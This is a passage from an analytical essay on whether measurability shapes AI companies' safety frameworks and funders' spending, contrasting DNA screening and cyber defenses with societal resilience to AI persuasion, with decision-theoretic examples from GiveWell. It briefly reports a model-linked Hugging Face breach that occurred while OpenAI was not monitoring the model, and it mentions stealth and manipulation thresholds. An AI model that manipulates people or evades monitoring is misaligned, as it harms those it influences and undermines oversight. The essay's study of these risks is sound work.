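The episode suggests that public failures also influence company rules. OpenAI had been measuring cyber capabilities for years, but the measurements did not prevent the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced monitoring that uses roughly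 an extra 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. No comparable public failure has forced OpenAI to rethink its approach to persuasion.

### DeepMind's threshold and the European code

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is a threshold at which a model could do severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches this one if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in specified high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said that DeepMind had built new tests with human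 participants to track the capability.

The definition makes the problem more manageable because DeepMind only has to determine how much a model can influence people in settings such as finance or health, not how resilient a society is. It ran the large experiment described earlier on that basis, and Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier results had already appeared in the documents for its model Gemini 3 Pro. A leading company can therefore test for manipulation as part of releasing a product. The method is still immature. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory, and OpenAI uses the same word to explain why it has no threshold.

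DeepMind's decision fits the streetlight argument in one way, because at least some of the means of measuring manipulation came before the threshold. Flynn and colleagues write that the threshold builds on earlier research into how AI manipulates people and how to evaluate it. If that research helped lead to the threshold, better measures can bring neglected risks into company rules.

DeepMind's next revision fits the argument less well. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, kept the manipulation threshold and added lower thresholds meant to catch less extreme harm sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research center GovAI, reports only two of these lower thresholds, one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. It calls the stealth threshold vague and says it is unclear which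 tests would show that a model had reached it. DeepMind therefore gave an early-warning threshold to a risk with no clear test and none to manipulation, although it had published its nine manipulation experiments only weeks before.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, took a different approach to risks that are hard to measure. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft had made tests for disinformation risks voluntary, as Goldman and Kahn reported. The final code, published that July, requires companies that sign up to the full safety chapter to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. A sample company framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the same four risks.

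The code also asks companies to set measurable risk tiers. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked a risk only if it was measurable, whereas the European code already lists the risk and makes the company responsible for finding a way to measure it. The code's approach seems better for a serious risk with poor measures, because it gives companies a reason to improve them. It also helps explain why manipulation reappeared in OpenAI's rules in 2026, when the company had a new legal requirement to meet but had not announced a new test.

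### Where the money goes

In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They mean resilience in a wide sense, of which resisting persuasion is only a part. No public budget separates chokepoint defenses from resilience to persuasion, so any comparison has to use programs that funders set up for other purposes. These are some of the larger published sums:

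| Funder or program | Amount | Purpose | Type of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (US) | About $3 billion in 2025 | Protecting civilian networks | Mostly chokepoint |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (US) | About $191 million in 2025 | Export controls of every kind | Chokepoint |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years from 2026 | A program that partly covers AI and cybersecurity | Partly chokepoint |
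| State Department office against foreign information manipulation (US) | More than $50 million a year, until April 2025 | Countering foreign propaganda | Diffuse |
| Press Forward, a coalition of foundations | More than $500 million over five years from 2023 | Local news | Diffuse |
| UK AI Security Institute, systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Protecting society from AI risks, including misinformation | Both |

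Among the American agencies, chokepoints received far more money. The cybersecurity agency's budget was about sixty times the State Department office's. But most of the cybersecurity agency's work began before anyone worried about AI, and hackers do visible damage every day, so the ratio is weak evidence that measurability steered the spending.

Among foundations, the order is reversed. Press Forward's pledges are five times Hewlett's. Its donors want to save local newspapers rather than defend against AI, though Seger counts local news among the things that keep a society's information sound. Including this money makes resilience to persuasion look much less neglected than counting only grants with AI in the title.

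Money has also not reliably gone to whatever is easy to count. The outputs of DNA screening can be counted, but the field still has very few full-time staff. Work on AI and cybersecurity also has countable outputs, but donors long neglected it.

### What funders give as their reasons

Coefficient Giving, the foundation known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest donors to AI safety. It chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much good extra money would do), and measurability is not a criterion. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, rejected it as a requirement in the 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. Karnofsky argued that good evidence is expensive to produce, so a funder that insists on it will struggle to support neglected causes. Karnofsky also accepted that a grant may be more than 90 percent likely to fail if success would be valuable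 enough.

A foundation can believe this and still favor work with measurable results, most likely when it judges tractability. A program officer who can see the share of screened orders rise will easily believe that money helps. The officer sees no such progress on resilience to persuasion and may conclude that the problem is intractable, when nobody can tell whether it is. Published criteria can't show how often this happens.

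The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 to two areas, health research and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It compared the second to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The restriction to "technical" solutions probably affects what gets funded more than measurability does. It favors better software for detecting dangerous DNA and makes funding for school lessons or local newspapers unlikely, even if their effects could be measured well.

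Sentinel Bio sets numerical goals for DNA screening, but its staff have also said that screening might one day deserve lower priority, which they would have no reason to say if the funder cared only about meeting those goals.

The UK AI Security Institute is harder for the streetlight argument to explain, because it has spent public money on studying persuasion. Its research agenda includes how AI influences people, and its staff worked on the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. However, those experiments, like DeepMind's, measure AI's persuasiveness, not society's resilience to it. Measurability may therefore affect which questions researchers ask about persuasion more than whether persuasion research is funded.

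### The American cuts of 2025

The sharpest change in funding for this kind of defense had little to do with measurement. In February 2025 US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. On April 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office in the table and accused it of silencing Americans. Two days later the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, said it would stop funding work against misinformation if that work could be used to infringe on constitutionally protected speech, and it began canceling existing grants.

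The people who ordered these cuts objected that the government had no business deciding which speech was false. None of them complained that the programs lacked good metrics. Their argument is serious and resembles Petersson's warning against a Ministry of Truth, but it applies just as much to a program with excellent data.

The dispute also threatened funding for a defense with countable outputs. In its 2026 budget proposal, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut about $491 million from the cybersecurity agency, which it accused of having concentrated on censorship. The agency had become a target because it had done some work on election disinformation. It also kept a catalog of exploited security flaws and set deadlines for repairing them, but this countable work did not prevent the proposed cut.

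The British government has also been cautious about speech. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This may partly explain why the institute studies how persuasive AI is but not which of the public's beliefs are wrong.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework on April 15, 2025, the day before the State Department office closed. The timing doesn't prove that the two events were connected, because a framework takes much longer than a week to write. A company that wanted to avoid political trouble had an obvious reason not to assess its models' influence on voters, but OpenAI did not mention this reason.

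### Measurability against its rivals

The rival explanations lead to different predictions, which the record supports to different degrees:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Measurability | Hard-to-measure risks lose out whatever they concern, and better tests bring them back | OpenAI demoted nuclear risks, and DeepMind's threshold followed research on manipulation. But both companies kept other risks with poor measures |
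| Severity and irreversibility | Persuasion drops out even if tests are good, and returns when the bar for harm is lower | Fits OpenAI in 2025. In 2026 the bar fell and manipulation returned, though without tiers |
| Tractability | Money goes to problems with a remedy that works | Hard to judge, since evidence on outcomes is thin for both kinds of defense |
| Free speech and partisan conflict | Support differs by country and changes with governments | Holds for the United States, and fits the contrast with the EU |
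| Doubt about the threat | Doubters approve of dropping persuasion, and strong evidence of harm restores it | The first part holds. OpenAI has not restored it, despite stronger evidence |
| Commercial interest | Companies drop tests that could delay products | Mixed, since OpenAI delayed its own models over cyber risks |

Persuasion is equally hard to measure in Washington and Brussels, and for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so measurability can't explain why they made different choices. It could still help explain why work on persuasion risk gets little support almost everywhere. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Mowshowitz noted that comparable frameworks at other companies had never included it.

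Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a nonprofit to detect AI fakes, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A persuasive model is useful to a company that sells to marketers, and a persuasion threshold might one day have kept such a model off the market. But a revenue motive doesn't easily explain why OpenAI kept its cyber threshold, which has turned out to be expensive, or why Google, which also sells AI models, adopted the persuasion threshold that OpenAI gave up.

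A narrower explanation is that persuasion can be measured, but only slowly and expensively, which puts it at a disadvantage when a company releases a new model every few months. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stressed that it was releasing models more often and so needed tests that it could run quickly and automatically. A computer can score a hacking test overnight, whereas DeepMind needed more than 10,000 people for its manipulation experiments. The explanation also fits the finding in *Whose Safety?* that nearly all AI safety papers rely on automated metrics. It remains a guess because OpenAI did not give it as a reason, but it fits the facts better than the claim that nobody can measure persuasion.

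It is hard to tell whether people discount AI persuasion because they doubt the threat or because it is hard to measure, since poor measurement can cause doubt. Someone who sees no reliable figures on AI manipulation outside the laboratory may reasonably conclude that there isn't much of it, or may be committing the McNamara fallacy of disregarding what can't easily be measured. New evidence makes the two easier to tell apart. The 2026 results in which AI beat champion debaters should lead a person with honest doubts to take persuasion more seriously, but they won't satisfy someone who wants a routinely collected figure.

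No study appears to have tested directly for this bias among people who fund work on AI risk. Researchers could do so quite cheaply by asking 100 grantmakers to divide a budget between a DNA screening project and a project on resilience to persuasion. All of them would see the same expert estimates of how much each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but half would also learn that the resilience project had a validated score that its staff could report every year. If that half gave the resilience project a larger share, even though the score did not change its expected benefit, that would be the streetlight effect.

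The experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect. With 50 people in each group, and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the share that people gave to resilience, the difference would have to be about 11 points or more. Asking each person about several pairs of projects would make smaller differences detectable. Grantmakers might also behave better in an experiment than in front of their own boards.

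OpenAI's promised revision will be a more natural test of whether measurability influences its framework. When the company dropped persuasion in 2025, it could have said that there was no good way to measure it. Its main competitor has since published one, with results from three countries. If OpenAI brings persuasion back and adopts similar measures, that will be good evidence that measurement was part of the obstacle. The other explanations will look stronger if it leaves persuasion out again.

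## When it is sound to favor what can be measured

Even if measurability steers spending on AI risk, the money may still be going to the right place. Favoring measurable defenses is sound when measurement helps people find and fix failures, or when the case for the alternative rests on an inflated guess. It is unsound when a funder treats an unproven benefit as no benefit. Global health donors have argued about this for years, and they have better records to draw on than AI funders do.

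### Failures that somebody can find

In 2022 GiveWell, a nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to them, made a $65 million grant for chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. Monitoring by Evidence Action, the charity that ran the dispensers, suggested that 5 million people in Uganda and Malawi were using them. In February 2026 GiveWell explained that independent surveyors had put the number below 2 million. Evidence Action's staff had judged chlorine levels by eye against a color wheel and interviewed too many of the more enthusiastic households. GiveWell did not renew its funding in those two countries, so it can spend the money on something better. The independent survey cost a little over $900,000, about 1.4 percent of the grant.

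This is the best argument for measurable programs, but it depends on an independent check. GiveWell's *Lookback* lists the data Evidence Action would collect among the original reasons for the grant, but the first warning came from a separate study of child mortality that happened to overlap with the program in Kenya. The same caution applies to DNA suppliers' reports about their own screening.

Taxpayers have good reason to want evidence that a school program against manipulation works. If nobody can evaluate the program, it can continue for decades without having any effect. If it makes pupils doubt true news as well as false, its organizers may mistake the extra suspicion for success. A government could even use it to teach people to trust the government, and critics would have no results to point to.

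GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) adds an argument about incentives. If donors give to whichever charity has the highest estimated value, however rough the estimate, a charity does best by announcing an ambitious goal and disclosing nothing that might lower its estimated value.

### An unproven benefit is not zero

Suppose a funder faces two equally large risks, an engineered epidemic and mass manipulation by AI, and has money for one program. A chokepoint program is certain to cut the first risk by 20 percent. A resilience program has a 0.4 chance of cutting the second by 60 percent, and otherwise does nothing. Its average effect is:

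0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 0% = 24%

A funder who counts only proven effects picks the chokepoint program and gives up four percentage points of expected protection. Weak evidence for the resilience program doesn't show that it fails. Because the program might help and can't hurt, its expected effect is above zero, and counting it as zero underestimates it.

But it is a large assumption that the resilience program can't hurt. If there is a 10 percent chance that it backfires and raises the risk by 40 percent, its average cut in risk falls from 24 to 20 percent, and its advantage disappears. The risk of cynicism and propaganda is therefore a more serious objection to resilience programs than the lack of proof.

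The example also treats the chokepoint program's 20 percent as certain. In practice, estimates of what DNA screening achieves come from models, so a funder who insisted on proven effects would have to reject both programs.

### Why hopeful guesses run high

The 0.4 is only a guess. If the chance of success is really 0.3, the resilience program cuts its risk by 18 percent on average, and the chokepoint program is the better choice. The two programs tie at one in three, so a little overconfidence is enough to reverse the decision. A funder who chose resilience when the chance was 0.3 would lose only two points, half of what the other funder lost by counting resilience as zero.

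When people pick the program with the highest estimated effect, that estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, even if the people making the estimates have no bias. Smith and Winkler described this in 2006 as the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) recounts. Suppose ten programs would each cut a risk by 20 percent, and estimates of their effects are typically off by 10 points in either direction. The program with the highest estimate will appear to cut the risk by about 35 percent, but it came first through luck and will cut the risk by only 20 percent. The overestimate is larger for programs with rougher estimates, and resilience to persuasion has some of the roughest.

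GiveWell's answer in 2011 was to pull each estimate toward what experience would lead one to expect, and to pull rough estimates harder. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Let *m* be the average effect of similar programs and *s* how much they vary, and let *e* be the new estimate and *t* its typical error (both *s* and *t* are standard deviations). Then:

adjusted estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

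Suppose the estimates for the two programs are 20 and 24 percent, with typical errors of 5 points for screening and 15 for resilience, and that similar programs vary by 10 points. The better choice then depends on how well similar programs have done:

| Average cut by similar programs | Screening, adjusted | Resilience, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 21.2% |

The adjustment favors screening in the first row but not in the second. Unfortunately, nobody knows the average effect of programs against AI persuasion, or even which programs are similar enough to count. GiveWell admits that this starting point is hard to justify and that different choices can cause major disagreements. It gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that adjusts its beer ratings in much the same way. When the site weakened its adjustment, little-known beers overtook the popular ones.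 (GiveWell now prefers to correct the individual inputs to an estimate skeptically rather than the final figure, according to its researcher Alex Cohen.)

The formula discounts extravagant, unsupported claims most heavily. If the typical program is worth 0, give or take 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, while an estimate of 1 with an error of 1 shrinks only to 0.5. This is a good reply to the argument that any program against AI persuasion must be worth funding because civilization is at stake, but a much weaker reply to a modest proposal with some trial data.

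### The case for hits

Holden Karnofsky, who also co-founded GiveWell, set out the opposing view in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, an approach that accepts many failures for a few enormous successes. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, an updated version of the essay, treats a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Its examples of past hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and is credited with saving about a billion people from starvation.

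Famous successes are a biased sample. Open Philanthropy conceded this in the 2016 essay. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often such bets succeed. Coefficient Giving also acknowledges disappointments. Its work on gene drives against malaria has not yet saved lives, and after COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came.

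The approach suits foundations better than ministries because, as Coefficient Giving itself argues, governments have to justify their decisions to voters, which leaves risky ideas for philanthropists. So a government may be sensible to prefer defenses it can account for, but a foundation with the same preference is wasting its freedom to take risks.

Resilience to persuasion is awkward even for a foundation to fund. The Green Revolution produced visible harvests, but if a society resists AI manipulation because of a grant made ten years earlier, the success is that something did not happen, and the funder will have trouble learning which of its grants worked. Coefficient Giving also says that it tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs". Its approach removes the demand for proof but keeps some of the preference for countable work.

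It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to favor safer grants. GiveWell, for its part, has become more willing to fund uncertain work. In 2025, for the first time, most of the money it directed (71 percent of $427 million) went to programs other than its top charities, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. GiveWell says this was because of how much the top charities needed that year, not because it thinks less of them.

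### What a test would be worth

Now suppose the funder can find out in advance whether the resilience program works. If it does, which has a 0.4 chance, the funder chooses it and gets a 60 percent cut. Otherwise the funder chooses the chokepoint program and gets 20 percent:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%

The test adds 12 points to the 24 that the funder could expect without it. The gain is different for other chances of success:

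| Chance that resilience works | Expected cut without a test | Expected cut with a perfect test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 0.3 | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| 0.4 | 24% | 36% | 12 points |
| 0.6 | 36% | 44% | 8 points |
| 0.9 | 54% | 56% | 2 points |

Two advisers who put the chance at 0.3 and 0.4 will recommend different programs, but they should agree on the value of the test. The test is most useful when the choice between programs is close, and of little use when one is clearly better.

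Real tests make mistakes. If a test is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the program works, the expected cut is 30.4 percent instead of 36. If it is right 60 percent of the time, the expected cut is 24.8 percent, hardly better than guessing. If testing used up a tenth of the budget and each program's effect shrank in proportion, the 80 percent test would still be worth running, with an expected cut of 27.4 percent, but the 60 percent test would not, with a cut of 22.3 percent. Below about 57 percent accuracy, even a free test is useless, because the funder should choose the resilience program whatever the result.

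Delay can also make a test worthless. If the program would run for ten years and the money is not spent until the result comes in, a perfect test has to finish within three years and four months to be worth the wait, and the 80 percent test within about two years. The funder can avoid most of this loss by paying for the resilience program in the meantime. A perfect test that takes five years then still adds 6 points. But AI models change quickly, and a result about how people respond to one generation of models may not hold for the next.

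Information is valuable only if it can improve a later decision. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* uses the example of choosing a coffee shop. Someone who will buy coffee near the office every day for a year should try all five local shops first, but someone in town for a weekend conference shouldn't bother. A funder is in the visitor's position if its budget is already committed, or if its board wouldn't pay for resilience whatever the trial found, because the results wouldn't change its spending.

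### Ways to decide without an agreed metric

When funders can't measure the answer to a question, they can ask experts through a Delphi study, a method the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts read a briefing, give estimates with reasons, see one another's answers and revise their own. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) call such panels standard practice for high-stakes questions that can't be settled by direct measurement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

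The results do not help a funder much in choosing between chokepoints and resilience. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. But the first category mixes persuasion with weapons development and hacking, so a funder can't compare persuasion with the dangers that chokepoints address. The funder would also need to know how much each program reduces its risk.

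Experts are often overconfident, too. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reviews 33 studies that tested experts on questions from their own fields whose answers the researchers knew or would soon learn. For each question, experts gave a range they thought was 90 percent likely to contain the true value. Only 87 of about 320 experts gave probabilities that were statistically believable given the true answers. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that giving more weight to experts with better scores beat a plain average in all but one of the studies. However, researchers can rarely check the answers to the questions they actually care about. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on behavior, as they do with persuasion. A panel on resilience could at least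 begin by forecasting the results of persuasion trials already under way, so that the funder would know which experts to believe.

Break-even analysis is a less demanding method, in which the analyst calculates how well a program would have to work to be worth choosing instead of estimating how well it does work. In the example, resilience needs a one-in-three chance of success, and a board may find it easier to judge whether the program's chance is at least that high than to agree on a number. Colson and Cooke describe a real case from the Great Lakes, where ships entering through the St. Lawrence Seaway had brought in invasive species. Using expert estimates of the damage, researchers calculated that closing the seaway to oceangoing ships would take 49 years to produce a net benefit. Milder measures would do so sooner.

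The Great Lakes study also repeated the error such methods are supposed to prevent. The experts were so uncertain about the damage to wildlife viewing that the researchers left it out of the total, which amounts to counting it as zero. Catastrophic risks create the opposite problem, because almost any program breaks even. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening, a $10 million program breaks even by removing a thousandth of the risk. DNA screening and media literacy could probably both pass, so the funder would still have to choose between them.

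A funder can avoid some of these comparisons by reserving a share of the budget for work with uncertain effects. The example allowed only one program, but spending on each usually brings diminishing returns. If half the money buys three-quarters of each program's effect, splitting the budget cuts the two risks by an average of 15 and 18 percent, a total of 33 points compared with 24 from resilience alone. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews partly because it can't settle which is right. GiveWell lets donors choose between a fund for its top charities and a fund for all its grants, including less proven ones. In 2025 the first raised $126 million and the second $154 million. Jackson (2026) argues similarly in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that for countries, resilience to AI accidents and misuse is a hedge that becomes more valuable as the risks get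 worse.

No formula gives the right size for the reserve when nobody knows the returns. The reserve can also protect bad programs, since they no longer have to compete with good ones. If "resilience" is defined loosely, the reserve may pay for hospital beds and security software, which are easier to report on.

Staged trials limit the loss by starting small and funding the next stage only if the first goes well, but they can be very slow. In January 2023 GiveWell funded the first phase of a trial of whether chlorinated water reduces child deaths (GiveWell, *RCT of Water Quality Interventions*). A year later it funded an extension without knowing how much longer the research would take, and it worried that the extra money would weaken the researchers' incentive to keep to the schedule (GiveWell 2024). In May 2025 it was still paying to find out whether a full trial was feasible (GiveWell,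 *In-Line Chlorination Research*). Early success also may not last. No Lean Season, a program that encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for seasonal work, raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points in early trials. A later trial across 110 branches of a lender found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 points in 2018.

That disappointing trial probably saved GiveWell far more than it paid for it, which shows why a funder might pay for measurement itself. GiveWell contributed $250,000 and, according to Brown in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, would otherwise probably have given the program $5 million a year. In another case, a $4 million trial of small payments to Nigerian parents who vaccinate their children found a larger effect than GiveWell had expected and led to more than $100 million in further grants. GiveWell spends about $10 million a year on new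 randomized trials, although Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025), in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, stress that this leaves less for programs that help people directly.

Brown gives a sample calculation for a $2 million study. It has a 30 percent chance of persuading GiveWell to move $10 million a year for ten years to a better program. GiveWell measures benefits against simply giving poor people cash. The better program does 11 times as much good per dollar as cash, and the current one 10 times as much, so each dollar moved gains one unit:

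0.3 × $100 million × (11 − 10) = $30 million

After discounting for time, that is worth about $24 million in cash transfers, or 12 times the cost of the study. The study therefore does slightly more good than spending the $2 million on the current program, which would be worth 10 times its cost.

The result depends on GiveWell having $100 million to move. If it had only $1 million a year, the same study would be worth 1.2 times its cost, and the money spent on it would do far more good in the current program. The need for a large budget is a serious obstacle for resilience to persuasion. Few funders have large budgets for it, so few can justify an expensive trial on their own, even though a good result might persuade others to pay. Several funders could share the cost of one trial, or a large foundation could count the money that other donors and governments might move in response as part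 of the trial's benefit.
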